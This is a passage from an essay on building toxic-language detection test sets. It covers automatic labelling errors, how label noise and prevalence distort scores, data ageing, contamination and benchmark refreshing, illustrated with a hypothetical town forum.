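| Same rate as the filtered Dutch tweets | 3.6% | 39% |
| Eastmere keyword search | 10% | 65% |
| Half toxic, half harmless | 50% | 94% |

The builders can't get the 94% by balancing the test set after labelling. If they draw 300 flagged posts and 300 others, about 104 of the flagged posts will be harmless and about 5 of the others will be toxic. A perfect detector would flag about 196 of the 300 posts labelled toxic, so its measured recall would be 65%.

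The flagged share is also a poor estimate of prevalence. In Eastmere it is 13% (520 of 4,000), although only 10% of the posts are toxic. If the builders know the labeller's error rates, they can correct the estimate with

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

where *q* is the flagged share. Here that gives (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which is 10%. The correction is fragile when toxic posts are rare. At a true prevalence of 3.6%, the labeller flags 7.9% of posts. If the builders think it clears 94% of harmless posts when it really clears 95%, the formula gives 2.4%. It also can't tell them which posts have the wrong label.

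### Labels from keywords

The Persian project added the 3,291 tweets it had labelled with its 604 keywords to its training data and tested its models on human labels, so the results show how the labelling errors affected the models. According to *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, the added tweets raised the macro F1 of ParsBERT, a Persian language model, from 57 to 69 out of 100, but lowered the score of the larger Llama 3 from 60 to 54.

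Even ParsBERT's precision for violent tweets fell, from 68% to 62%. The main cause was words such as "die" and "explode", which Persian speakers often use jokingly or to exaggerate. In one tweet that the model misclassified as violent, someone jokingly tells another person to die for adding too much sugar.

If these keyword labels had been used as the test's correct answers, a detector that classified the joke as harmless would have been marked wrong. The test would also have labelled hateful tweets with no listed keyword "neutral" and penalised any detector that flagged them. The Nigerian study showed that most hateful tweets may fall into this group.

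### Labels from several classifiers

Builders can combine several models in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) did this in *SOLID* for more than nine million English tweets, which they collected by searching for very common words such as "the" and "of". Their four models ranged from a simple one based on word frequencies to the language model BERT. But all four were trained on the same hand-labelled dataset of about 14,000 tweets, so they could share any bias in it.

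The nine million tweets are training data. For the test set, the team took other tweets, sorted them by the models' confidence, and labelled most of them by hand. The study counts swearing at nobody in particular as offensive, so its "offensive" label is broader than toxic language.

| Models' answer | Tweets | Wrong according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, confident | 2,380 | 193 (8%) |
| Offensive, unsure | 835 | 165 (20%) |
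| Not offensive, unsure | 278 | 145 (52%) |
| Not offensive, confident | 2,500 | not checked |

The errors were concentrated in tweets that were difficult for the models to classify. Nobody checked the 2,500 confident "not offensive" labels, which make up 84% of the harmless part of the test set. If only 2% of them are wrong, the set contains 50 offensive tweets labeled "not offensive", and a detector that correctly flags them will be marked wrong.

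Keeping only the labels on which the models are confident makes the test too easy. BERT had a macro F1 of 0.98 on the confident tweets and 0.56 on the unsure ones, though the first score is partly circular because BERT had helped to sort the tweets. A simple check for 22 swear words scored 0.94 and 0.58 on the same two groups. The models' confidence evidently depended heavily on swearing, so a test made only of confident labels would measure little else.

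### Labels from a scoring service

Perspective API gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and researchers choose a cut-off above which they call a text toxic. RealToxicityPrompts (2020) used these scores to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both parts.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) scored the same texts again in February 2023. The number of prompts labelled toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 because Jigsaw had retrained the model. The new version therefore labelled some texts harmless that the earlier one had labelled toxic. The comparison used no human labels, so it can't show which version was more accurate.

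The retraining also affected comparisons between language models. The team rescored existing outputs from 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that uses RealToxicityPrompts. Some of the original scores were only months old. The results changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic.

Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after Perspective API closes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

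Existing labels will remain after Perspective API closes, but new ones will have to come from another source. If builders add posts to a test set that Perspective API labelled, the old and new posts will be labelled by different standards. Developers will also be unable to score a new language model's outputs on RealToxicityPrompts the same way earlier models' outputs were scored.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, archived Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive preserves a baseline for comparison, but it contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible and open-weight models with clear version numbers, which researchers can keep and run again. They found no classifier with both a citable version and a clear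 definition of what it measures.

Their review of 241 papers also describes researchers who trained models on labels from Perspective API and then graded them with the same service. A model that had learned the service's mistakes would get credit for them. Some of those mistakes depend on the language of the text. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that the service rates German text as more toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

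### Labels from language models

*Something Just Like TRuST* compares several kinds of labeller on 982 human-labelled texts, 47% of them toxic. RoBERTa, a small language model, had been trained on other human-labelled texts from the same collection, while the large language models received only instructions.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 50% | 48% | 77% |
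| GPT-4o | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 72% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 78% | 71% | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 79% | 76% | 82% |

If the best method did as well on the nearly 290,000 texts that the team labelled automatically, about 60,000 of those labels are wrong. The team's benchmark results are based on the human labels, so these errors affect only people who test on the automatically labelled texts.

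RoBERTa's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless texts. If its error rates were the same in Eastmere, only 28% of the posts it flagged there would be toxic. That estimate may be too low, because the harmless texts in TRuST came mostly from datasets about hate speech and were probably harder to classify than ordinary forum posts. But angry criticism of Councillor Dunmore would be hard to classify in the same way.

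*ToxiREX* instead used a language model to help choose which comments people would label. Its team divided about 4.5 million Reddit comments into chains of replies, used GPT-4o to judge which chains contained toxic language, and kept about 10% of them. GPT-4o then sorted comments into rough categories so that the team could choose a varied sample. For the test set, three people labelled each comment in that sample, and the model's output did not affect the final label.

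Using a model only to select comments for human annotators is much safer. If it selects a harmless comment by mistake, the annotators label it harmless, and it becomes a useful difficult example. But if it rejects a toxic comment, the annotators never see it. The team expected few such losses because language models tend to flag too much. However, they asked the model whether a comment was hate speech, so it may have rejected chains that contained only personal insults. Builders who select posts this way can check for missed toxic posts by labelling a random sample of what the model rejected.

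### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 10% of a test set's labels are wrong, and the errors are random. A detector that is truly 95% accurate agrees with the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10), so it scores 86%. One that is truly 90% accurate scores 82%. If *a* is the true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels,

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

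Random labeling errors lower both detectors' scores but leave the better detector ahead. They also shrink the gap between the scores from five points to four, so the builders need about 56% more posts to be equally sure the gap is real.

Shared errors can reverse the order. The table assumes the same 10% of wrong labels.

| Detector | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the labeller's | 95% | 86% |
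| Errors unrelated to the labeller's | 90% | 82% |
| Shares half of the labeller's errors | 90% | 90% |
| Copies the labeller | 90% | 100% |

A detector that shares half of the labeller's mistakes scores four points higher on the test than a better detector. This can easily happen when a language model has labelled the test set and the builders then use the set to compare that model, or a closely related one, with others.

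### Errors that follow a pattern

Trend-based keywords select political arguments, where language models seem especially likely to flag harmless text. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, ran GPT-4o on comments that people had labelled harmless. It wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive words than of those without, but the comments without offensive words were far more common and made up about half of the false alarms.

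To find out what else led the models to flag harmless comments, the team gave three models short examples without offensive words and asked them to describe a possible author and situation for each. The models described a debate, a conspiracy theory or a political argument more often for comments they had wrongly flagged than for those they had not flagged.

The team also ran a more direct experiment, because an imagined scene doesn't prove why a model flagged something. They added a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying that it came from a discussion of politics, the workplace or a neutral topic. The political introduction raised the share of false alarms by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points compared with the neutral one. Mentioning Republicans raised it by up to 1.2 points. These effects are small, and the models are now old. A one-line introduction may also have a weaker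 effect than a comment that is itself about politics.

In Eastmere, an error rate one percentage point higher would add 36 harmless posts to the 180 already flagged. Such errors could affect every post in a test set about the hotel, whereas a test set drawn from a whole forum would dilute them with posts on other topics, such as bus fares and lost cats.

Errors are also more common on posts that people find difficult to label. TRuST annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56 on whether a text was toxic. For *ToxiREX*, agreement was between 0.32 and 0.60, depending on the language, and the two annotators in the Dutch keyword study agreed even less at first. An automatic labeller may call a post toxic when only two of three residents would have done so, and a detector that agrees with the third resident is then marked wrong.

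A different problem arises when a test set gives each text only one harm label. A post that calls farm workers vermin and threatens to burn down a hotel is both hate speech and a threat. If it is labeled only "hate speech", a detector that reports both loses points for reporting the threat.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, measured how often a text fits more than one category of toxicity. They used three datasets, mostly of questions to language models and the models' answers. For each of 15,063 validation and test items, ten people chose every category that applied from a list of 15. Majority votes produced 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 per item. If each item had kept only one of its labels, a detector that named all the correct labels and no others would have had a precision of 63%, because the dropped labels would have counted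 as errors. Keeping one label per item doesn't affect a test of whether a post is toxic, but it makes separate scores for insults, threats and hate speech unreliable.

Even when labels are correct, a model can sometimes guess them from features irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks that ask a model to judge from a picture and a request whether a situation is safe. In one benchmark, unsafe pictures tended to be larger. A rule that used only image size got 82.3% of the labels right, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. After the researchers corrected for size, the rule did no better than chance. Builders of a text test can check for similar shortcuts by trying to predict the labels from a post's length, date, thread or matched keyword alone.

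### The case for automatic labels

The usual argument for automatic labelling is that it costs less. Kou and colleagues estimate that human labelling cost about 1.5 cents per comment for one large dataset, while Rahman and colleagues paid about 52 cents per tweet for three workers' judgments. At those prices, hand labelling would cost between $135,000 and $4.7 million for SOLID's nine million tweets, and between $60 and about $2,100 for all 4,000 Eastmere posts. The saving is therefore decisive for a huge training set but modest for most test sets.

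Automatic labelling also spares people hours of reading abuse, which can cause lasting psychological harm, as Pozzobon and colleagues point out. Partly automatic labelling helps too, because people have less to read once a model has removed the obvious cases.

Consistency is another advantage. A fixed model with a fixed prompt applies much the same standard to the last post as to the first, whereas people get tired and make mistakes. When the English annotators of *ToxiREX* reviewed some of their disagreements about what a comment implied, they found that they had made mistakes in 2% to 21% of the comments, depending on the question. But a model can also be consistently wrong, and it stops being consistent if the provider changes it without notice.

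The best argument for automatic labels is that models keep improving. The language models in the TRuST comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably do better than 75–78%. The 2026 evidence comes from related tasks. For KSAFE-MM, Kim and colleagues had two language models judge whether other models' responses were harmful, and counted a response as harmful if either judge did. The resulting labels matched human judgments on 81.3% of 300 responses. About half would have matched by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.626. The sample deliberately included many politically and culturally sensitive responses, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher. Barrios and Barrios measured 88.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the benchmark with the image-size problem, and 92.0% on the corrected version.

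Neither figure measures how well a model labels toxic posts, and an overall percentage is a poor guide anyway when toxic posts are rare. The share of harmless posts that a labeller correctly labels as harmless then matters most. If that share were 99% instead of 95% for the Eastmere labeller, 90% of the posts it flagged would be toxic instead of 65%. A current model may well be that good on some forums, but the builders can find out only by comparing its labels with those of people who know the town.

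### A minimum human check

If the final test set has 600 posts, people should simply label all of them. With three readers per post, that is 1,800 judgments, and the automatic labels then serve only to select the posts. For a set of 50,000, the builders can check a random sample from each category, including the posts labelled harmless. Suppose they check 200 from each of four:

| Automatic label | Posts | Wrong in sample of 200 | Estimated wrong labels |
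|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1,000 | 40 (20%) | 200 |
| Insult | 9,000 | 50 (25%) | 2,250 |
| Hate speech | 5,000 | 60 (30%) | 1,500 |
| Harmless | 35,000 | 6 (3%) | 1,050 |

About 5,000 of the 50,000 labels (10%) are wrong. Pooling the four samples without weighting them by category size would give an error rate of 19.5%.

The harmless category has the lowest error rate, but it may still contain about 1,050 toxic posts, more than the total number of posts labelled as threats. Builders who checked only flagged posts could measure the labeller's precision but not how many toxic posts it missed. The harmless category also needs the largest sample. With 6 errors in 200 posts, the true error rate could be about 1% to 6%, or roughly 500 to 2,200 toxic posts. Checking 1,000 harmless posts would narrow that range considerably.

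Three people should read and label each post without seeing the automatic label, which might influence them. At least some of these readers should come from the community concerned. They should be able to choose more than one kind of harm for a post, and the builders should keep the individual votes. If the set covers several disputes or languages, each needs its own sample, since an automatic labeller that does well on posts about bus fares may do badly on posts about the hotel.

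The checked posts can also serve as a small test set. The builders run every detector on them, weight the results by category size, and compare them with the results on the full set. If one detector leads on the automatic labels but falls behind on the human ones by more than chance would explain, it probably makes the same mistakes as the labeller, and the builders should go by the human labels. They should also publish the labeller's exact version, the prompt or cut-off, and the labelling date, so that others can repeat the process while the model remains available.

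## How the data age as topics and words change

A test set about the Fairview Hotel starts to go out of date as soon as labelling ends. This can happen in four ways, and researchers have studied some much more than others.

### Four kinds of ageing

The data age most obviously when topics disappear. Once the council has decided about the hotel, Eastmere's residents may start arguing about a quarry instead. The labels on the hotel posts are still correct, but the posts no longer resemble the ones a detector has to judge.

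Words also change meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult.

Norms about what is offensive can also change, so people might now label the same post differently. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) point out in *No Time Like the Present* that a newspaper, for instance, may change its threshold for rejecting readers' comments.

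Finally, language models can answer a published test correctly from memory. Developers train them on huge collections of web pages, which may include the test posts and even their labels.

Justen and colleagues use a standard way to separate changes in topics from changes in norms. If *x* is a text and *y* its label, then

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) p(*y* | *x*)

New topics change p(*x*), the distribution of texts people write, while new norms change p(*y* | *x*), the distribution of labels a given text would get. A new sense of a word can change both. When a model learns the test set, the model changes but neither distribution does. After norms change, builders can relabel the posts they have, but after topics change, they need new posts.

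Most of the research is about changes in topics. To measure a change in norms, researchers would need similar groups of people to label the same posts years apart. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites earlier evidence that annotators' judgments of abusive language shift between labelling sessions, though its own experiment only simulates one. If labels can change between sessions, a difference between labels from 2020 and 2026 doesn't prove that society's norms have changed.

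### Why an old test set does a different kind of harm

An old training set makes a detector worse on current posts. Testing the detector on current posts will reveal this problem, which an old test set can hide.

Suppose Eastmere's forum has two detectors, one trained during the hotel dispute and the other two years later, during the quarry dispute. The table shows the share of toxic posts each one catches.

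| Detector | Hotel posts | Quarry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained during the hotel dispute | 80% | 55% |
| Trained during the quarry dispute | 78% | 79% |

If the forum's owners still test on hotel posts, the older detector will score 80% and the newer one 78%, so they will keep the older one. It will then miss 45% of the toxic posts about the quarry, while the newer one would have missed 21%.

Most studies of ageing train a detector on old posts and test it on newer ones, so they measure how much old training data hurts the detector's performance. They also matter for test sets because they show how quickly posts from one period stop representing the next, and how much a score can depend on drawing the training and test posts from the same period.

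### Five datasets split by date

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, split five datasets into training and test posts in two ways. In the random split, the training and test posts both covered the whole period. In the chronological split, they trained on the earliest 70% of posts and tested on the latest 15%. They sorted the abusive and harmless posts separately, so the share of abuse was the same in every part and couldn't affect the comparison.

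The table gives macro F1 out of 100 for RoBERTa on the English data and BERT on the rest.

| Dataset | Period | How the builders found posts | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | 33 months | Slurs, disputes, a TV show | 83.26 | 66.33 | 16.93 |
| Italian tweets | 26 months | Neutral words for immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 74.85 | 65.13 | 9.72 |
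| Spanish tweets | 10 months | Random tweets filtered with word lists | 73.44 | 72.67 | 0.77 |
| Chinese comments on sexism | 8 years | General gender terms | 77.52 | 76.81 | 0.71 |
| English tweets (Founta and colleagues) | 10 days | Mostly at random | 88.49 | 87.99 | 0.50 |

The largest loss came mainly from *My Kitchen Rules*, the Australian cooking competition whose initials Waseem and Hovy had used as a search term. The chronological test tweets began in March 2015, when many viewers were insulting the show's contestants, but the training tweets hardly mentioned the show. A RoBERTa model already trained on other hate speech data caught 84% of the abusive tweets in the random split but only 40% in the chronological one.

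Many of the tweets the detector missed attacked a contestant by first name. One viewer called Kat a horrible person and wanted her eliminated. The annotators knew the show and labelled the tweet sexist, but the detector had no examples that linked the name to abuse of women. It usually did better when a tweet also contained a gendered word such as "girls" or "blondes".

The later tweets weren't harder in general. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a language model that received an instruction but no training tweets from the dataset. It scored 71 on the chronological test tweets and 64 on the random ones, perhaps because the later tweets contained more swearing. This suggests that the other detectors did badly because of their old training examples. But three accounts wrote most of the abuse in this dataset, so splitting it by date may have separated authors as well as time periods.

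Jin and colleagues then removed words tied to particular topics, including the contestants' names. With the largest set of words removed, the gap between the better RoBERTa model's random-split and chronological scores shrank from 12.93 points to 9.65. But the model got no better at judging later tweets: its chronological score fell from 74.71 to 72.11. The gap shrank because the random-split score fell further, from 87.64 to 81.76, so familiar topic words had evidently added about six points to that score.

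The Chinese comments lost very little in eight years, and Jin and colleagues suggest that general keywords age better than keywords from current events. This makes sense, since people will keep using "gender discrimination" long after a television season ends. If this is true, trend-based keywords have a real drawback, because they make a test set current but also make it age faster.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Only three of the five datasets cover more than a year, and only one of them used event keywords. The Chinese and English datasets also differ in language, platform and type of abuse (the Chinese one covers only sexism). The Italian tweets are a counterexample, because their builders used neutral words for groups of people and the detector still lost almost ten points. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few dated datasets for a controlled comparison.

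### How quickly a detector falls behind

Two other studies suggest that data can age within months. Justen and colleagues cite Florio and colleagues (2020), who trained two detectors on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on monthly samples from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, a BERT model lost 0.227 of its F1 and an older type of classifier lost 0.284. The topics changed with the news. In January 2019, for example, many tweets were about a rescue ship that the Italian government had refused to let into port.

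A fall in the share of hateful tweets over the period may have caused part of the loss, since a lower share tends to reduce F1 for hate speech. But Florio and colleagues found that training on tweets closer in time to the test helped a great deal, while adding more data did not. This is better evidence of ageing because it compares detectors on the same test tweets.

The German study by Justen and colleagues makes the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. A newspaper gave them 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, including the 16,850 that its moderators had rejected. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equal number from the whole period. They then tested both on the same comments from November 2019 onwards, none of which was in either training set.

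The classifier trained on the whole period had an F1 of 0.632, compared with 0.590 for the one trained on older comments. The gap grew from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.12 in March 2020, when Covid-19 became the main topic of discussion. The word "corona" occurred 3,019 times in the comments of March and April. These classifiers relied on counts of words and word pairs, so new vocabulary probably affected them more than it would a current language model.

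In a second experiment, the team divided the comments into five periods of four months, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but fell little or not at all when they were older. Justen and colleagues suggest that newspapers build on old stories, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary.

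If new detectors still do well on old posts, a good score on an old test set is no evidence that a detector can handle current posts. Both detectors catch 78–80% of the hotel posts, so the Eastmere owners would see no warning sign in those results.

### Do models get worse on newer hate speech?

In *Hatevolution*, a study of fixed tests, Di Bonaventura and colleagues gave 20 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Perspective API, about 3,000 labelled English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset and calculated F1 for each year from 2017 to 2022. Most models were worse at identifying hateful posts from later years but better at identifying harmless ones. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues think the models rely too much on older meanings of words and miss newer ones.

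The paper's scores suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the share of harmless posts changed. FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, so it probably labelled everything harmless. Its F1 on harmless posts still rose from 0.67 to 0.83, and a model that gives every post the same answer can't have improved.

The size of the change follows from the definition of F1. If a model labels everything harmless, its recall for harmless posts is 1 and its precision equals their share, *h*. Its F1 is then *F* = 2*h*/(1 + *h*), which gives

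*h* = *F*/(2 − *F*)

For FLAN-T5-small, *h* is 50% in 2017 and 71% in 2022. The hateful share therefore fell from about 50% to 29%, and this lowers F1 on hateful posts even if a model is exactly as good as before:

*F*₁ = 2*pr* / [*pr* + *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and *f* is the share of harmless posts that it flags. GPT-4o's two F1 scores for each year are enough to work out *r* and *f*.

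| | 2017 | 2022 if GPT-4o had not changed | 2022 from the published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful share | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| Hateful posts caught | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 31% | 31% | 36% |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The change in prevalence alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.76 to 0.63, which is about four-fifths of the fall. GPT-4o flagged more harmless posts by 2022, but it apparently caught the same share of hateful posts in both years, which doesn't fit the idea that it was missing newer forms of hate.

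*Hatevolution* does not include this calculation, which depends on two assumptions. The first is that FLAN-T5-small labelled every post harmless and did not mistakenly flag a few harmless ones. The second is that the posts counted were typical, since the researchers left out answers in the wrong format. The figures for 2017 are also imprecise, since several models' scores for that year are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts.

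### Do fixed benchmarks rank models correctly?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared how the 20 models ranked on the Reddit posts and on four fixed benchmarks, including HateCheck and the adversarial entries from Dynabench. They report rank correlations between −0.15 and −0.28, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. They conclude that fixed benchmarks are unreliable as language changes. But the 90% confidence intervals all include zero, so the correlations don't establish that models that do better on a fixed benchmark tend to do worse on the Reddit posts.

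There is also a more serious problem, because the correlations don't match the scores in the paper's own tables. The usual formula for a rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Applying it to the published scores gives strongly positive results:

| Fixed benchmark | Reported correlation | Recalculated from the published scores |
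|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 |

With 20 models, even the lowest of these has a 90% interval that starts at about 0.37. The fixed benchmarks therefore predicted fairly well how the models would rank on the Reddit posts, though partly because the list includes some very weak models that do badly on everything.

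The older test sets were less reliable for choosing among the better models. Three versions of RoBERTa, trained on the later rounds of Dynabench, took the first three places on both HateCheck and Dynabench but came ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. GPT-4o came first on Reddit but eleventh on the Implicit Hate Corpus. These differences may have little to do with age, since text written to fool a detector also differs from ordinary Reddit posts in style and subject.

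### New words in old sentences

In another experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaced one word with a recently coined one, such as "doomscrolling", while keeping the meaning as close as possible. A model that processed both sentences correctly should therefore have given them the same label.

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective API in 2.9%. A low rate isn't always good, because a model that labels everything harmless would have a rate of 0%.

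The experiment didn't compare the new words with ordinary synonyms, so the changes may show that the models were sensitive to any rewording, not just to new words. Coinages like "doomscrolling" aren't insults, so the experiment is more informative about how models react to unfamiliar words than about whether they recognise a new slur. The models are also old by now, and the training data for current ones contains these words many times.

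### When older posts are harder

A Persian dataset shows the opposite trend. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. GPT-5, given no training examples, had an F1 of 60 out of 100 on the 2013 tweets and 91 on the 2022 tweets. A Llama 3 model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 scored 58 and 88 on the same two sets.

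Prevalence also changed here, but in the other direction. The published percentages imply that about 18% of the 2013 tweets were hateful, compared with about 48% in the peak year. Higher prevalence would raise F1 in the later years but wouldn't affect recall, and GPT-5's recall also rose, from 66% to 88%. The early tweets therefore seem to have been harder for GPT-5.

Age may not be the main reason for the low scores on old tweets. Bokaei and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on tweets from all ten years, and it still scored only 64 on tweets from 2013, compared with 90 on those from 2022. They found that the early tweets had a more varied vocabulary, partly because of the names in them. The early tweets also gave the model fewer hateful examples to learn from. An old test set may therefore stay difficult without being a good guide to current posts.

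### Words that gain a hateful sense

A word that becomes an insult usually keeps its old meaning. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) narrowed 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive language to a dictionary of 19 such words, including "snowflake", "curry" and "pansy".

They used Wiktionary to find words with both a neutral and an offensive sense. They kept the 2,503 that occurred at least four times each in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then used a small language model, given the definitions but not the word itself, to reduce the list to 522.

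The researchers hid the word because language models tend to apply a word's current meaning to its past uses. If a word is offensive now, a model may treat its older uses as offensive too. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work for this tendency and designed their method to account for it, but they didn't measure it.

Next, they asked two Gemini 3 models to judge the words twice, once as a linguist from the early twentieth century and once as a modern one, to find words that the two roles judged differently. The word lists from two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, and those from different models by about 5%. Because the results were so unstable, the team combined ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found, and then removed four by hand.

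The 19 words are useful examples, but they can't be used to estimate how many words have changed. They include all five words that the team had chosen in advance as a check, but the instructions for the historical role had named one of these, "snowflake", as inoffensive. All 19 words moved from harmless to hateful, because old newspapers rarely printed slurs, so the list can't show how often people reclaim a slur or stop using it as one.

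A test set should include both senses of a word. If "pickers" appears in the Eastmere set only as an insult, the test won't show whether a detector also flags a farm's advertisement for apple pickers. Labels on old posts can be wrong too, because a language model that learned the insult from the hotel dispute may label an advertisement from ten years earlier as abusive. Builders can reduce this risk by giving the model each post's date and having people check old posts that contain words whose meaning has changed.

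### Models that have seen the test

Other kinds of ageing make a test less relevant, but contamination, where test data end up in a model's training data, also makes it easier. According to *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), the training data of GPT-3 and C4, a large collection of web text, both contained test data from several benchmarks. A newer model with a later training cut-off can be trained on tests that were unpublished when its predecessor was trained.

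One way to look for this is to search web data for the test items. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes such a search for six multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, for each item and treated exact matches as items that models had very likely seen.

Forum posts complicate this method because they were public before anyone put them in a test set. If a post appears in the training data, a model may have been trained on its text, but not necessarily on its label. A published file that contains both text and labels is a much greater risk.

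Exact matching can also miss training data that is similar to the test data but not identical. In the experiments for *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, training GPT-2 Large on such data often helped as much as training it on the test data itself. The tasks were summarising and answering questions, so the effect may differ for toxic language. But a model trained on thousands of other labelled posts about the Fairview Hotel could gain an advantage even if its training data included none of the test posts.

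A model can't have trained on posts written after its cut-off, but later models might have. The Eastmere builders could keep half of their labelled posts private and compare a model's scores on the two halves. Since both halves come from the same month, changes in topics or norms should affect them equally. If a new model does clearly better on the published half, it has probably learned some of the answers.

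## Whether to refresh the test set or keep it fixed

Once the hotel dispute is over, the Eastmere builders can replace the posts in their test set with new ones about the quarry, or keep using the old set. A refreshed set contains the arguments and insults that detectors face now, and a new language model is less likely to have trained on it. A fixed set lets the builders compare this year's detector with last year's, and lets other researchers repeat a published test and get the same result.

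Refreshing also has a less obvious cost, because a new edition usually differs from the old one in several ways at once.

### Two editions of the Eastmere test

Suppose residents label 600 hotel posts for the first edition, and half are toxic. Last year's detector catches 80% of the toxic posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so its F1 for toxic posts is 0.84. For the second edition, the builders collect 600 quarry posts, of which only 120 are toxic, and have a language model label them. This year's detector gets an F1 of 0.71, and the forum's owners conclude that the new detector is worse.

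In this example the classifier is actually better. On hotel posts, it would catch 90% of the toxic posts and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. The table shows how its score moves as the builders make each change in turn.

| Test posts | F1 of this year's detector |
|---|---|
| Hotel posts, half toxic, correct labels | 0.92 |
| Quarry posts, half toxic, correct labels | 0.88 |
| Quarry posts, one-fifth toxic, correct labels | 0.79 |
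| Quarry posts, one-fifth toxic, the model's labels | 0.71 |

The quarry posts are slightly harder, so the detector catches 85% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 7.5% of the others. The lower prevalence then reduces its precision. The language model also mislabels 20 of the 120 toxic posts as harmless, and the detector loses points for correctly flagging 17 of them. Making the changes in a different order would divide the loss differently, but the total would be the same. Readers can't work out this breakdown from the two published scores, 0.84 and 0.71, alone.

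### A shared block of posts

The builders can avoid the mistake by keeping 200 of the hotel posts, half of them toxic, in the second edition with their labels unchanged. They then run both detectors on both groups of posts. Suppose last year's detector catches 60% of the toxic quarry posts and wrongly flags 12.5% of the non-toxic ones.

| Detector | Shared hotel posts | New quarry posts |
|---|---|---|
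| Last year's | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| This year's | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Within each column, the posts and labels are the same, so the difference comes from the detectors. This year's detector is ahead on both.

A block this small can be enough because both detectors judge the same posts, and only the posts where they disagree matter. Suppose this year's detector catches 12 toxic posts that last year's missed, and misses 2 that last year's caught. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

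The builders should also save each detector's answer to each post. They can then compare a new detector on those posts with one that has been shut down, as Perspective API soon will be. To compare the two on new posts, they would have to run the old detector again, which may be impossible.

A block of posts shared across editions becomes dated and can leak, like any fixed test. The builders can keep it private and replace a third of it each year with posts from the latest edition, so that consecutive editions always have posts in common. Comparisons over many years are then less certain, because they combine several year-to-year comparisons and each adds some error.

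The labelling guide, including its definitions and examples, should stay the same too. Before a new labeller starts on the quarry posts, the builders can have it label the shared block without seeing the old labels. In this example, it would probably miss about 17 of the block's 100 toxic posts, and the builders would know something was wrong before publishing a score.

They should also report results separately for each topic and month. The share of toxic posts caught and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged are more useful than F1 alone, since neither changes merely because toxic posts become rarer. If a detector does worse only on quarry posts from May, the builders can read those posts and look for a new nickname.

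### What regularly updated benchmarks do

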